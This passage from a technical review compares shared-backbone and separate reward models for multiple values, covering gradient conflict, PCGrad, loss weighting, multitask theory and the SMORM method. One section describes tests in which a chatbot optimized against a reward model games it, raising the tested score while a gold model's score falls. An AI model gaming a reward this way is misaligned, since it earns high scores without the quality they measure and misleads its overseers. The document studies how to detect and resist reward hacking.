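| Design | Variation explained (A, B) | Pairs ranked correctly (A, B) |
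|---|---|---|
| One shared dimension, equal weights | 80%, 80% | 85%, 85% |
| One shared dimension, A weighted nine to one | 99.7%, 41% | 98%, 72% |
| Two separate one-dimensional models | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Two shared dimensions | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The separate models are perfect because each can learn its own direction. But they also have two dimensions in total, while the shared model in the first two rows has one. With a second dimension, the shared backbone can pass on both features, and the heads can use the weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so the shared model is as accurate as the separate ones.

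The loss also depends on the angle between the arrows. If they were 10° apart, the halfway direction would rank 97% of pairs correctly for each value. At 90°, where the values are unrelated, it would rank 75% correctly. Beyond 90° the loss shrinks again, because a head can have a negative weight. Two values that are exact opposites can share one dimension with no loss, with one head using *z* and the other using −*z*. A pooled reward model can't do this because it has only one score, so every pair it ranked correctly for one value would be wrong for the other.

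Interference in this example depends on the capacity of the shared part, the loss weights and the angle between the values, so sharing doesn't always cause it.

### Too little shared capacity

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analyse the general version of this example in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. Their network has a shared linear layer with *q* dimensions and a linear head for each of *k* tasks, trained on a weighted sum of squared errors. If *q* is at least *k*, the network can reach the lowest possible loss on every task at once, whatever the loss weights. If *q* is smaller and no task's best predictions are a linear combination of the others', the network has to trade off accuracy on some tasks against accuracy on others. In the Shanghai simulation of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, each of the three values depends on a different road feature, so a shared linear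 layer with three dimensions would be enough to avoid this trade-off.

A developer can test whether capacity is the problem by widening the shared part, keeping the data the same, and seeing whether the gap to separate models closes. The fairest comparison gives both designs the same total number of parameters. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) reports a similar test on control tasks, in which a system picks a type of action and then its numerical settings. It compares separate output heads for each type of action with one shared head, and with a shared head widened to the same parameter count. On the harder version of a goal-scoring task, the ordinary shared head did as well as the separate ones, even though measured interference stayed clearly above zero. On the easier version, the shared head fell slightly behind only when it had fewer parameters. So measured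 interference doesn't by itself mean that accuracy has suffered.

A developer can fix this by widening the shared layer, or by raising the adapter's rank if the values share one. They could also add a small private adapter for the one value that the model learns less accurately. However, *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) shows that in the linear setting, once the shared layer has as many dimensions as there are tasks, the tasks stop helping each other as well as interfering with each other. The joint model can then overfit when a value has few labels, just as a separate model would.

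### Opposing gradients

The backbone's gradient is the weighted sum of the gradients for all the values, so a step that improves one score can worsen another. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a well-known method for dealing with this problem. It defines two gradients as conflicting if their cosine similarity is negative, meaning they point more than 90° apart.

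Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is strongly curved. They call this combination of three conditions the "tragic triad". The larger gradient then determines the step, and because of the curvature, the step helps that gradient's task less than predicted and hurts the other task more. Conflict alone is not harmful, they say, because following the average gradient is still the right way to lower the total loss.

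Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ conflict, it replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

and treats $g_j$ in the same way. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 0) and the honesty gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −1.8, so they conflict. Their plain sum is (2.4, 0.8), and its dot product with the honesty gradient is −0.8, so a small step against this sum increases the honesty loss. PCGrad changes the two gradients to (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8), which add up to (1.92, 2.24). The dot product of this new sum with the honesty gradient is +0.64, so the honesty loss falls. The safety loss also falls, but about 20% more slowly than with the plain sum.

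The new sum is also exactly 1.2 times the original safety gradient plus 2.8 times the original honesty gradient, so PCGrad took the same step that a plain sum would have taken with those loss weights. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always amounts to changing the loss weights at every step, with some randomness when there are more than two tasks.

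Projecting gradients doesn't add capacity to the model. In the two-feature example with one shared dimension, the gradients are exactly opposed whenever the shared direction lies between the two arrows, because turning it towards A turns it away from B. PCGrad then cancels both gradients and stops. It could stop on A's arrow, leaving B with 70% of pairs ranked correctly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge such stopping points but expect them to be rare in practice, because gradients from small random batches are seldom exactly opposed.

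Opposed gradients can also be a symptom of too little capacity rather than a separate problem. When joint training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses for two values, their weighted gradients on the shared parameters cancel at the minimum, so they are either both zero or exactly opposed. With a second shared dimension, both would be zero at the end of training.

A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients can indicate conflict, but random batches produce some negative cosines even within one task. *MorphAct* (2026), a paper on robot control, therefore compares cosines between tasks with cosines between independent batches from the same task. It also takes one training step on one task and measures how the loss on another task changes. For a reward model, the second test is more informative because it directly measures whether training on a batch of honesty labels increases the safety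 loss.

Zhang and colleagues propose a middle option between one shared model and a separate model for each objective. They estimate how well objectives do when trained together, then group the compatible ones and train one model per group. On control tasks, groups based on estimated losses did better than groups based on gradient similarity, by 16% or 19% (the paper gives both figures). This is another reason not to rely on gradient similarity alone when deciding which values should share a model.

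### Plain sums against special methods

PCGrad was one of many methods that changed how gradients are combined. Yu and colleagues reported that it improved multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. Two studies from 2022 then cast doubt on whether such gains came from resolving conflicts between gradients.

Kurin and colleagues retested PCGrad and several competing methods on image classification, street-scene analysis and simulated robot manipulation. For comparison, they minimized the plain sum of losses with standard single-task techniques such as dropout, weight penalties and early stopping. No special method consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad also needs a separate gradient for every task, which made it roughly 35 times slower on a benchmark with 40 facial attributes. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours and PCGrad more than a week. Kurin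 and colleagues suggest that the special methods work mainly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less compute can also do.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and plotted a curve of the best trade-offs between the two languages. Every special multi-task method they tried gave results on the same curve as plain training. A larger model improved the whole curve, which suggests that extra computation is better used to increase model size.

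They also found that the choice of which learning rates to search is a likely source of false gains. When a search included only three rates, that choice changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. A new method can look better than the baseline only because it was tuned more carefully.

These results don't prove that a plain sum is always enough. Hu and colleagues construct a case with three tasks and one shared dimension in which no fixed set of loss weights reaches the most balanced of the best trade-offs. But this problem arises only when the model lacks capacity, and a wider layer would remove it. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a successor to PCGrad, makes a different criticism: PCGrad doesn't minimize any clear objective at each step, and it works well only if it projects the gradients in random order. The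 "conflicting" part of a gradient may therefore not always be the right part to remove.

### One value dominating

If special methods mostly change the loss weights, a developer needs to know when the weights are wrong. Two equally important values can end up weighted nine to one by accident if one has nine times as many labels as the other and training averages the loss over all the labels together.

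Unequal rating scales can have a similar effect. Training squares each error, so without ArmoRM's rescaling, an error of one tenth of the scale would count about five times as much on UltraFeedback's ratings as on HelpSteer's.

Differences in loss size aren't always harmful. On the street-scene data of Kurin and colleagues, the loss for estimating depth was about a tenth of the loss for labelling objects, but no special method clearly beat simply adding the losses. Giving each task equal influence isn't always best either. Xin and colleagues had 41 million training examples for French and 0.6 million for Romanian. Plain training with an uneven 30-to-70 split gave the best results on both languages, while the special methods settled near equal weights and did worse on new sentences. Giving a small dataset too much weight can make the model overfit it.

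Domination can be detected by retraining with a few different loss weights and measuring accuracy on each value separately. If raising the honesty weight improves accuracy on honesty and barely changes it on safety, the old weight on honesty was too low, and changing the weights fixes the problem completely. If accuracy on safety falls, there is a trade-off between the two values. This happens in the two-feature example with one dimension, where going from nine-to-one to equal weights raises accuracy on B from 72% to 85% but lowers it on A from 98% to 85%. Reweighting there only shifts the error caused by the missing dimension from one value to the other.

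Loss weights can matter even when the model has enough capacity, because they affect how quickly the model learns each value, and developers usually stop training long before every loss reaches its minimum.

### One stopping point

A model trained for too long fits noise in its training labels, so developers save checkpoints (copies of the model) during training and keep the one that does best on held-out data. With a joint model, they normally keep one checkpoint for all the values.

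Suppose comfort has few labels and safety has many. After 1,000 steps, a joint model gets 76% of held-out comparisons right on comfort and 80% on safety. After 3,000 steps, comfort has dropped to 72% because of overfitting, and safety has risen to 86%. The average has risen from 78% to 79%, so the developer keeps the later checkpoint. Separate models could stop at different times and keep 76% and 86%. The joint model therefore loses four points on comfort, even if the gradients never conflict and the model has plenty of capacity.

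Choosing a separate stopping point for each model can distort comparisons between separate and joint training. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trains language models on several domains with reinforcement learning. It keeps the checkpoint from each single-domain run that is best for that domain, and the checkpoint from each mixed run that has the best average. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but any advantage of the single-domain models then reflects the combined effect of separate parameters and separate stopping points.

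If the values' held-out accuracies peak at very different times, a plot of each one over training will show the problem. The simplest remedy is to save a different checkpoint of the joint model for each value. Kurin and colleagues do this for the street-scene data, choosing a separate best model for each metric. Training is still fully shared, but the developer must run several copies of the network to get all the scores. Reducing a value's loss weight once its accuracy peaks takes less compute. This slows the overfitting, but labels for the other values can still change the backbone that the value's head uses.

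### How far this applies to large pretrained backbones

According to Hu and colleagues, large reward models have far more dimensions than they need. IntelliReward's heads receive 2,880 numbers and score three objectives. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives on top of an eight-billion-parameter model. The final layer seems unlikely to be too narrow in either case.

However, the result concerns the lowest loss a model could reach on its training data. It doesn't guarantee that a short training run will reach that loss, or that the model will score new responses correctly. The trainable part may also be much smaller than the backbone. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 can change each weight matrix along only 16 directions. If several values share the adapter, that may be too few for all of them, even though the backbone has thousands.

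Recent work on language models with several rewards gives a mixed picture of how often gradients conflict:

- *ORPG* (2026) trains a model to be both useful and harmless. The two gradients had a positive average cosine for most of training, and the projection step acted only 6.5% of the time on average.
- *GD$^2$PO* (2026) reports persistent conflict between helpfulness and safety. But it counts responses that one reward rates above average and the other below, so the two rewards can disagree about many responses while their gradients over a whole batch still point in similar directions.
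- *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains one language model both to find relevant database columns and to write queries. Conflict stayed high throughout, and the paper reports that PCGrad was needed to keep training stable.
- *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) finds frequent conflicts between subject areas. They vary a lot between parts of the network, so it applies the projection to each part separately.

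All four train the model that writes the text, using existing rewards. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* also trains a text model, with one output head per objective, and reports "limited interference", meaning that shifting the mix of heads towards one objective left the other measures fairly stable. Together, these papers suggest that conflict depends on the particular objectives and is not a general property of large shared backbones.

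The most direct evidence on reward models comes from Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on a public dataset of human comparisons, using six pretrained language models and three random seeds. For each pairing of language model and seed, they trained one reward model only on helpfulness comparisons, one only on harmlessness comparisons, and one on both, with all parameters trainable.

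In the SmolLM2 family of language models, the accuracy gap between the mixed model and the two specialists shrank as the models grew. The mixed model's held-out accuracy was about 6 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million, and only 1 point below at 1.7 billion. A shortage of capacity would produce this pattern. But the older GPT-2 family showed no such trend, with gaps of 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points for the small, medium and large versions. The largest GPT-2 model also had by far the most variable results when trained on both values.

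Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the most active neurons in each specialist and found that the helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons found in only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. An overlap of 50% makes the shared group about twice as large as either unshared group, which explains some of this difference but probably not all of it.

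They also copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. A score of +1 meant that both specialists' activations changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 meant they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.5, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, it was −0.04 compared with +0.09, too small a difference to show much.

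These results make competition inside shared parameters plausible, but the mixed model also pools the labels and gives a single score. If one set of labels favours refusing a request and the other favours answering it, that score is trained in both directions. A larger model might do better simply because it can tell from the request which standard the annotators were using. Tanwar and Atanasova also kept only one checkpoint of the mixed model, chosen by held-out accuracy, so the values shared a stopping point.

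Giving each value its own head would remove the need to guess the standard, and saving a checkpoint per value would remove the shared stopping point. If the joint model still trailed the specialists after these changes, and the gap closed as the shared part grew, that would be much stronger evidence that capacity was the cause. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* uses separate heads on a shared backbone and argues that joint training helps. But it assumes that attribute scores tend to rise together with overall preference, which is the favourable case where the angles between the arrows are small.

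## What is lost when values share nothing?

Separate networks prevent negative transfer between values, but they also prevent positive transfer, so honesty labels can't improve the safety score. A shared backbone learns its features from every value's labels, so it has to learn a feature that matters for several values, such as whether a response contradicts itself, only once. This helps most when a value has few labels of its own.

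Sharing a backbone can also protect against the quirks of a single dataset. Suppose the safe responses in a safety dataset happen to be shorter than the unsafe ones. A separate safety network may learn that shorter responses are safer, and nothing in its training data corrects this. A narrow backbone that also serves nine other values tends to learn features that fit several datasets over a feature that fits only one. But sharing doesn't protect against a quirk that all the datasets have. For example, most of ArmoRM's 19 scores rise with verbosity, so training a backbone on all 19 would reinforce that link.

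There is a practical loss too. A shared backbone processes each response once for all the heads, while ten separate networks need ten passes.

### Counting parameters

A linear example shows how much sharing can save in labels. Suppose there are 10 values, each response has 100 features, and each value's true score is a weighted sum of these features. Every value has 200 rated responses, and each rating equals the true score plus random noise with variance σ². A least-squares fit absorbs some of this noise. With *p* free parameters and *N* labels, the average squared error of the fitted scores is

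$$\frac{p}{N}\,\sigma^2$$

A separate model for one value has 100 parameters and 200 labels, so its error is 0.50σ².

Now suppose the ten values are different mixtures of the same three underlying features, each of which is a weighted sum of the original 100. In geometric terms, the ten weight vectors lie in a shared subspace of three dimensions. A shared model needs 3 × 100 parameters to define the underlying features and 3 × 10 to mix them into the ten scores. That makes 330 parameters for 2,000 labels, and an error of 0.165σ². (Nine of the 330 are redundant, because the three features can be recombined without changing any score. Leaving them out gives 0.16σ².)

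These figures apply to the responses in the training data. On new responses with normally distributed features, the separate model's error is about 1.01σ², because 200 labels are barely enough for 100 parameters. The shared model has six labels per parameter, so its error grows much less on new responses. The simple count therefore favors separate models.

With 20,000 labels per value, the error falls to 0.005σ² with separate training and 0.00165σ² with sharing. Sharing still divides the error by three, but there is little error left to remove, so it now matters more if the values don't fit a shared subspace exactly. Suppose the ten values don't quite fit into three dimensions, and the best shared subspace leaves an average error of 0.01σ² that no amount of data can remove.

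| Labels per value | Separate models | Shared, subspace exactly right | Shared, subspace slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.0165 | 0.0265 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.00165 | 0.01165 |

The errors in the table are multiples of σ². Separate models overtake the slightly wrong shared model at about 6,700 labels per value.

The misfit may also be concentrated in one value. If comfort accounts for all of it and the other nine values fit the subspace, comfort's permanent error is about 0.1σ². A separate comfort model then becomes better at roughly 670 labels, but the other nine values should keep sharing the subspace no matter how many labels they have.

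Sharing helps even more when a developer adds an eleventh value with only 20 labels. If the three underlying features are already known, the new value needs only three weights, and its error is 3σ²/20 = 0.15σ². A separate model would have to estimate 100 weights from 20 labels, which is impossible without further assumptions. It would need about 670 labels to reach the same error.

Sharing no longer reduces the number of parameters once the shared part needs as many dimensions as there are values, as in the Shanghai simulation by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. With three values and three shared dimensions, a shared model has at least as many parameters as three separate models.

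### What theory can guarantee

The shared model's error has two parts. If *d* is the number of features, *r* the dimension of the subspace, *T* the number of values and *n* the number of labels per value, it is

$$\left(\frac{rd}{nT} + \frac{r}{n}\right)\sigma^2 = (0.15 + 0.015)\,\sigma^2$$

The first part of the count comes from estimating the subspace and is divided among the values. The second comes from fitting each value's own weights. The count is only a heuristic, because the least-squares formula doesn't strictly apply to the shared model, which multiplies unknown parameters together.

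Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, prove an upper bound with the same two parts. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, it is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2 d}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{r}{n}}$$

plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. The corresponding bound for separate learning is proportional to √(*d*/*n*). As the number of values grows, the first term vanishes and sharing wins by a factor of √(*r*/*d*), or 0.17 in the example.

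With only ten values, though, and ignoring the unknown constants, the bound is 0.67 + 0.12 = 0.79 for sharing and 0.71 for separate models. Both numbers are upper limits on the error, so they don't show which approach has the lower error.

To prove that sharing is better, Maurer and colleagues compare an upper bound on the error of shared learning with a lower bound on the error of separate learning. The comparison assumes noise-free yes-or-no labels, and the lower bound applies only to separate methods that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Shared learning is guaranteed to have lower error if *n* is much larger than *r* but much smaller than *d*, and *T* is much larger than *r*²*d*. The worked example is far outside this range because it has more labels per value than features and would need many more than 900 values.

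Simulations by Maurer and colleagues show that the proof is very conservative. With 50 features, 2 or 5 shared dimensions, and 5 to 150 tasks, sharing already did better when there were many tasks and few labels for each. They attribute the gap between theory and simulation partly to loose estimates in the proof.

They also simulated models with the wrong number of shared dimensions. Accuracy fell slightly when the model allowed five and the true number was two, but severely when it allowed two and the true number was five. Even then, sharing beat separate learning when there were few labels and many tasks. This matches the first row of the table, where the separate model's noise outweighs the shared model's misfit. When a developer doesn't know the true number, allowing too many shared dimensions is safer than allowing too few.

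Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, study what happens when a new task arrives with *m* labels of its own. One of their theorems covers logistic regression, which makes it directly relevant to reward models. The Bradley–Terry model with a linear score is a logistic regression on the difference between two options' features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error on the new task is at most

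$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r^2 d}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{r}{n}}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{r}{m}}$$

compared with √(*d*/*m*) for learning it alone. The number ν measures how evenly the earlier tasks cover the subspace. If they all point in similar directions, ν is close to zero and the guarantee is worthless.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- The shared subspace really exists, and the model can represent it.
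- The inputs for all tasks come from the same distribution.
- The earlier tasks together cover every dimension of the subspace.
- Each earlier task has at least on the order of *d* labels, and the new task has at least on the order of *r*.

Reward model training often doesn't meet these conditions. Safety labels usually come from dangerous requests and correctness labels from factual questions, so the inputs differ. Nine versions of helpfulness count as nine values but may cover only one dimension, and the resulting features could be useless for a new safety head. Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't confirm the figure of 0.165. With weight vectors of length 1 in three dimensions, ν is at most 1/3, which multiplies the part in brackets by at least three.

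Maurer and colleagues don't assume that an exact shared subspace exists, so their work makes it clearer what happens when there isn't one. They bound how far a trained model falls short of the best possible shared model. If the best shared model is inaccurate on comfort, more labels bring the trained model closer to that inaccurate model.

### SMORM

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* makes the fullest case for sharing in reward models. Its method, SMORM, trains one backbone with several heads. One head gives an overall score and is trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The others score individual attributes and are trained on ratings with squared error. The two losses have equal weight by default. The comparisons and ratings can come from different responses.

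The paper claims that joint training improves both the overall score and the attribute scores. Training on ratings of several attributes should make the backbone represent more aspects of quality, which makes the overall score harder to exploit. Comparisons are cheaper to collect than ratings, so a large set of them should give the attribute heads better features than they could learn from scarce ratings alone.

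The experiments used two sources of ratings. HelpSteer2 contains about 20,000 responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback contains 240,000 responses rated by GPT models. Most of the comparisons came from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. The main benchmark was RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, so random guessing gets about 50%.

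| Score tested | Backbone | Baseline's labels | Labels that SMORM adds | Baseline | SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of attributes | Llama 3B | HelpSteer2 ratings | Comparisons derived from the same ratings | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| Average of attributes | Llama 3B | UltraFeedback ratings | Comparisons derived from the same ratings | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Average of attributes | Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 ratings | 40,000 comparisons | 66.0 | 79.9 |
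| Average of attributes | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback ratings | 400,000 comparisons | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Overall score | Mistral 7B | 40,000 comparisons | HelpSteer2 ratings | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Overall score | Mistral 7B | 400,000 comparisons | UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 | 79.8 |

In the last four rows, SMORM trains on two datasets and the baseline on one, so the gains show that the second dataset is useful and that a shared backbone can learn from it, but not that one shared backbone is better than two separate ones. SMORM also beat the baseline in the same comparisons with the smaller Gemma 2B, by 4.6 to 13.0 points.

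The ratings improved the overall score more with 40,000 comparisons than with 400,000, on both backbones. The parameter count predicts this, but the source of the ratings also changed. SMORM led the best of the other single-score methods, which included ensembles and extra regularization, by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The paper took the figures for those methods from earlier work.

The first two rows are better controlled because SMORM uses no new responses or human judgements, only the existing ratings turned into comparisons. But this adds a second kind of loss, and RewardBench also tests comparisons, so the gain could come from training on comparisons rather than from one value helping another. The gain was also uneven. With HelpSteer2, accuracy on reasoning rose from 54.2% to 73.3% while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 55.8% to 50.7%. With UltraFeedback, chat rose from 70.3% to 90.2%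 and reasoning fell slightly.

The paper claims that SMORM lets a 7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same ratings, by 89.0 to 88.8. But the smaller model also had 40,000 additional comparisons, started from a different language model and used a gating network to weight its attributes. An 8-billion-parameter version tied with ArmoRM at 90.4 using 20,000 rated samples to ArmoRM's 585,400, but the starting model and the comparison data were also different. Because of these differences, neither result shows the effect of sharing alone.

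### What SMORM shows about single values

None of the experiments gives each attribute its own backbone. The "separate" attribute baseline still uses one backbone for all its attributes, so the paper compares attributes that share a backbone with overall preference to attributes that share one only with each other. RewardBench also doesn't measure grounding coherence for any of the attributes.

The closest evidence comes from an analysis of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies response style. In its "normal" pairs, both responses have the same style, so their verbosity scores should be about equal. The variance of the difference between these scores was 0.55 for the attribute-only model and 0.08 for SMORM. For complexity, the variances were 1.29 and 0.11. This looks like the protection from quirks that sharing is supposed to provide.

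The results on the other pairs are less encouraging. In the "hard" pairs, the better response is concise and the worse one is detailed, so the better response should get the lower verbosity score, but SMORM scored it 0.33 higher on average. In the "easy" pairs, where the better response is the detailed one, SMORM scored it 0.30 lower. A reversed sign in the paper's verbosity scale could explain both results. If the signs are as the paper defines them, joint training produced a verbosity head that tends to rate concise responses as more verbose than detailed ones, even though the average of the attributes became a better guide to overall quality.

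SMORM's theory doesn't rule out a high overall score for a response that does badly on one attribute. Under its first theorem, a high overall score guarantees a minimum only for the average attribute score, minus an error term. A response with excellent helpfulness and terrible coherence can meet this minimum.

According to a second theorem, joint training lowers the error of both kinds of heads. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely labels determine a model's parameters. Every extra head adds information about the shared parameters, so their estimates become more precise. But the proof assumes the model has enough capacity to fit all the heads without bias. In the linear example, this means assuming the shared subspace is exactly right, in which case sharing can't do lasting harm.

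Joint training did some harm in the paper's own results. SMORM beat both baselines at most of the weights tried for the attribute loss, which ranged from 0.01 to 10. At 0.01, its attribute average fell slightly below that of a model trained on ratings alone. At 10, its overall score fell slightly below that of a model trained on comparisons alone. In both cases, the score that fell was the one given too little weight in training.

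### Tests of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns high scores without the quality the scores are meant to measure. To test for it, the researchers optimized a Gemma 2B chatbot against each reward model and checked its responses with a "gold" reward model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. If the score from the reward model being tested rises while the gold score falls, the chatbot is exploiting a flaw in the tested model.

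They used two optimization methods. The first was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot. Removing the penalty leaves more room for reward hacking. The second was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, with *n* up to 405.

When the reward models and the chatbot trained on the same kind of data, the ordinary reward model's gold score under PPO rose slowly and then fell. The score for GRM, a rival method that adds a text-generation loss to the reward model, rose faster and then fell similarly. SMORM's gold score rose throughout, whether the researchers used the overall head alone or averaged it with the attributes.

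In a harder test, the researchers trained the reward models on a different dataset, Skywork80K. This test included the paper's best comparison for isolating the effect of sharing. They trained an overall model and an attribute model separately on the same labels as SMORM, then combined their scores. They kept only ratings for responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so SMORM had no extra text to learn from. With Gemma 2B as the backbone, the separate pair resisted hacking better than GRM did, but SMORM did clearly better than the pair under both kinds of optimization. The pair had two full backbones and SMORM had one, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the pair did worse.

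In best-of-*n* sampling, the separate pair even did worse than the overall model alone. The researchers conclude that the weak attribute model lowered the average. The result is therefore good evidence for sharing when one set of labels is small, but weaker evidence when every value has plenty of labels. The paper reports these results only as curves. The gold model is also itself a pooled reward model, so a better gold score does not mean a more accurate score for each value. With Mistral 7B as the backbone, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear hacking in this harder test, though SMORM still did better than both.

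GPT-4o also compared the chatbots' responses to 500 prompts after PPO training. The chatbot trained against SMORM won 71% to 76% of comparisons with the one trained against an ordinary reward model, and 66% to 70% with the one trained against GRM. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may have favoured longer answers.

A further analysis tries to explain the difference. Training against the ordinary reward model raised the chatbot's complexity and verbosity scores and lowered the other three, while training against SMORM raised all five. But these scores came from SMORM's own attribute heads, so the chatbot trained against SMORM was graded by the same backbone it was optimized against. Its improvement is weak evidence unless the gold model's scores also support it.

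### What a common pretrained backbone already supplies

A good defense of separate training is that reward models for text rarely start from scratch. If each value's model begins as a copy of the same pretrained language model, the models already share most of their features, along with any biases in those features. Training them separately loses only what they would have learned from each other during fine-tuning.

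The linear example shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose pretraining has already reduced the 100 features to 20 that contain everything the values need. With 200 labels per value, the separate error falls from 0.50σ² to 0.10σ² and the shared error from 0.165σ² to 0.045σ², so the advantage of sharing shrinks from 0.335σ² to 0.055σ². If pretraining has isolated exactly the three underlying features, each value can fit its own three weights with an error of 0.015σ², and sharing has no advantage. Maurer and colleagues likewise say that multitask learning isn't worth the extra computation if the data already have about as few dimensions as the shared representation.

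IntelliAsk's accuracy barely depended on whether the pretrained backbone was trainable, which suggests that little would have been lost there by not fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning appears to matter more in SMORM's experiments with Gemma 2B and 400,000 comparisons. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, the last two columns below, test the models on data unlike their training comparisons.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
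|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone with a trained head | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Backbone trained on comparisons | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| SMORM, overall score | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

On Unified-Feedback, fine-tuning on comparisons added 8.3 points to the frozen model's score, and SMORM added another 3.9. On HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, fine-tuning added 7.0 points and SMORM another 9.8. So even with a pretrained backbone, a model can gain more from other labels during fine-tuning than from its own. SMORM's extra points again combine the effects of sharing and of adding HelpSteer2's ratings, so they overstate what separate models would lose if each value already had good labels.

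## What do the experiments show?

No reward-model study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of separate parameters on accuracy for each value. The existing experiments also change something else, usually the data, the loss or the number of scores. A direct test could train one model with shared parameters and another with separate parameters on the same labels, change only which parameters those labels update, and compare accuracy on each value.

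### What a fair test needs

The two designs should match in these respects:

- They start from the same backbone, with the same pretrained weights.
- Each value has the same labels and the same loss, and training goes through those labels equally often.
- Each value has its own head, because a shared model with only one score would be a pooled model.
- The researchers put the same effort into tuning both designs, which for the shared model includes its loss weights.
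- The stopping rule is the same. For example, both designs keep a separate checkpoint for each value.
- Both designs score the same held-out pairs, and the researchers report accuracy on each value over several random seeds.

Two separate networks have twice as many parameters as one shared network of the same shape, so a comparison can't match both the size of each network and the total size. A simple solution is to train the shared model at two sizes, one matching a single separate network and one matching all of them combined. If the separate models beat only the smaller shared model, their lead probably comes from the extra parameters.

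The number of test pairs also matters, because the gaps in this field are often only a few percentage points. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 1.4 points. If each design scored a different set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the gap between them would be 1.9 points. When both score the same *n* pairs, only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap. If these make up a share *d* of the total, then

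$$\text{standard error of the gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With *d* = 10% and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is 1.0 point. A one-point gap would need about 4,000 shared test pairs to reach two standard errors. Differences between training runs add further variation, so a single seed isn't enough.

Two studies come close to a fair comparison of per-value and joint training. Tanwar and Atanasova used the same backbones and seeds for their specialist and mixed models, but the mixed model had one score for both values. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trained an overall score and a group of attribute scores on the same labels, both jointly and separately, but it never trained the attributes separately from one another.

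### Per-value training in two simulations

The clearest measurements of per-value training come from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who know every value's true score because they simulate it. After training, they drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned scores ordered each pair as the true scores did. They treated two trajectories as tied if their scores differed by 0.04 or less, a rule that affected fewer than 7% of comparisons. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

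In the firefighting simulation, with 10,000 training comparisons, the learned scores reproduced 99.5% of the preferences about professionalism and 98.7% of those about proximity. For weighted mixtures of the two values, they reproduced between 98.7% and 99.4%, so the error rate was no higher than for proximity alone. In Roadworld, a simulation of route choice in Shanghai, 7,000 training comparisons were enough to reproduce all the preferences about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and those for every mixture tested.

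Roadworld is a very easy test, though, because each value's true score is one of the network's three inputs. The network has no hidden layers and just three non-negative weights that add up to 1, so training only needs to move nearly all the weight onto the right input.

The firefighting values are harder to learn, but the simulation has only 1,200 states and 7 actions, or 8,400 combinations. The 9,000 training trajectories contain 450,000 steps, so each combination appears dozens of times on average. A network could do well by nearly memorizing the scores. The labels also contain no noise. A reward model for text is much harder to train because almost every response is new and annotators often disagree.

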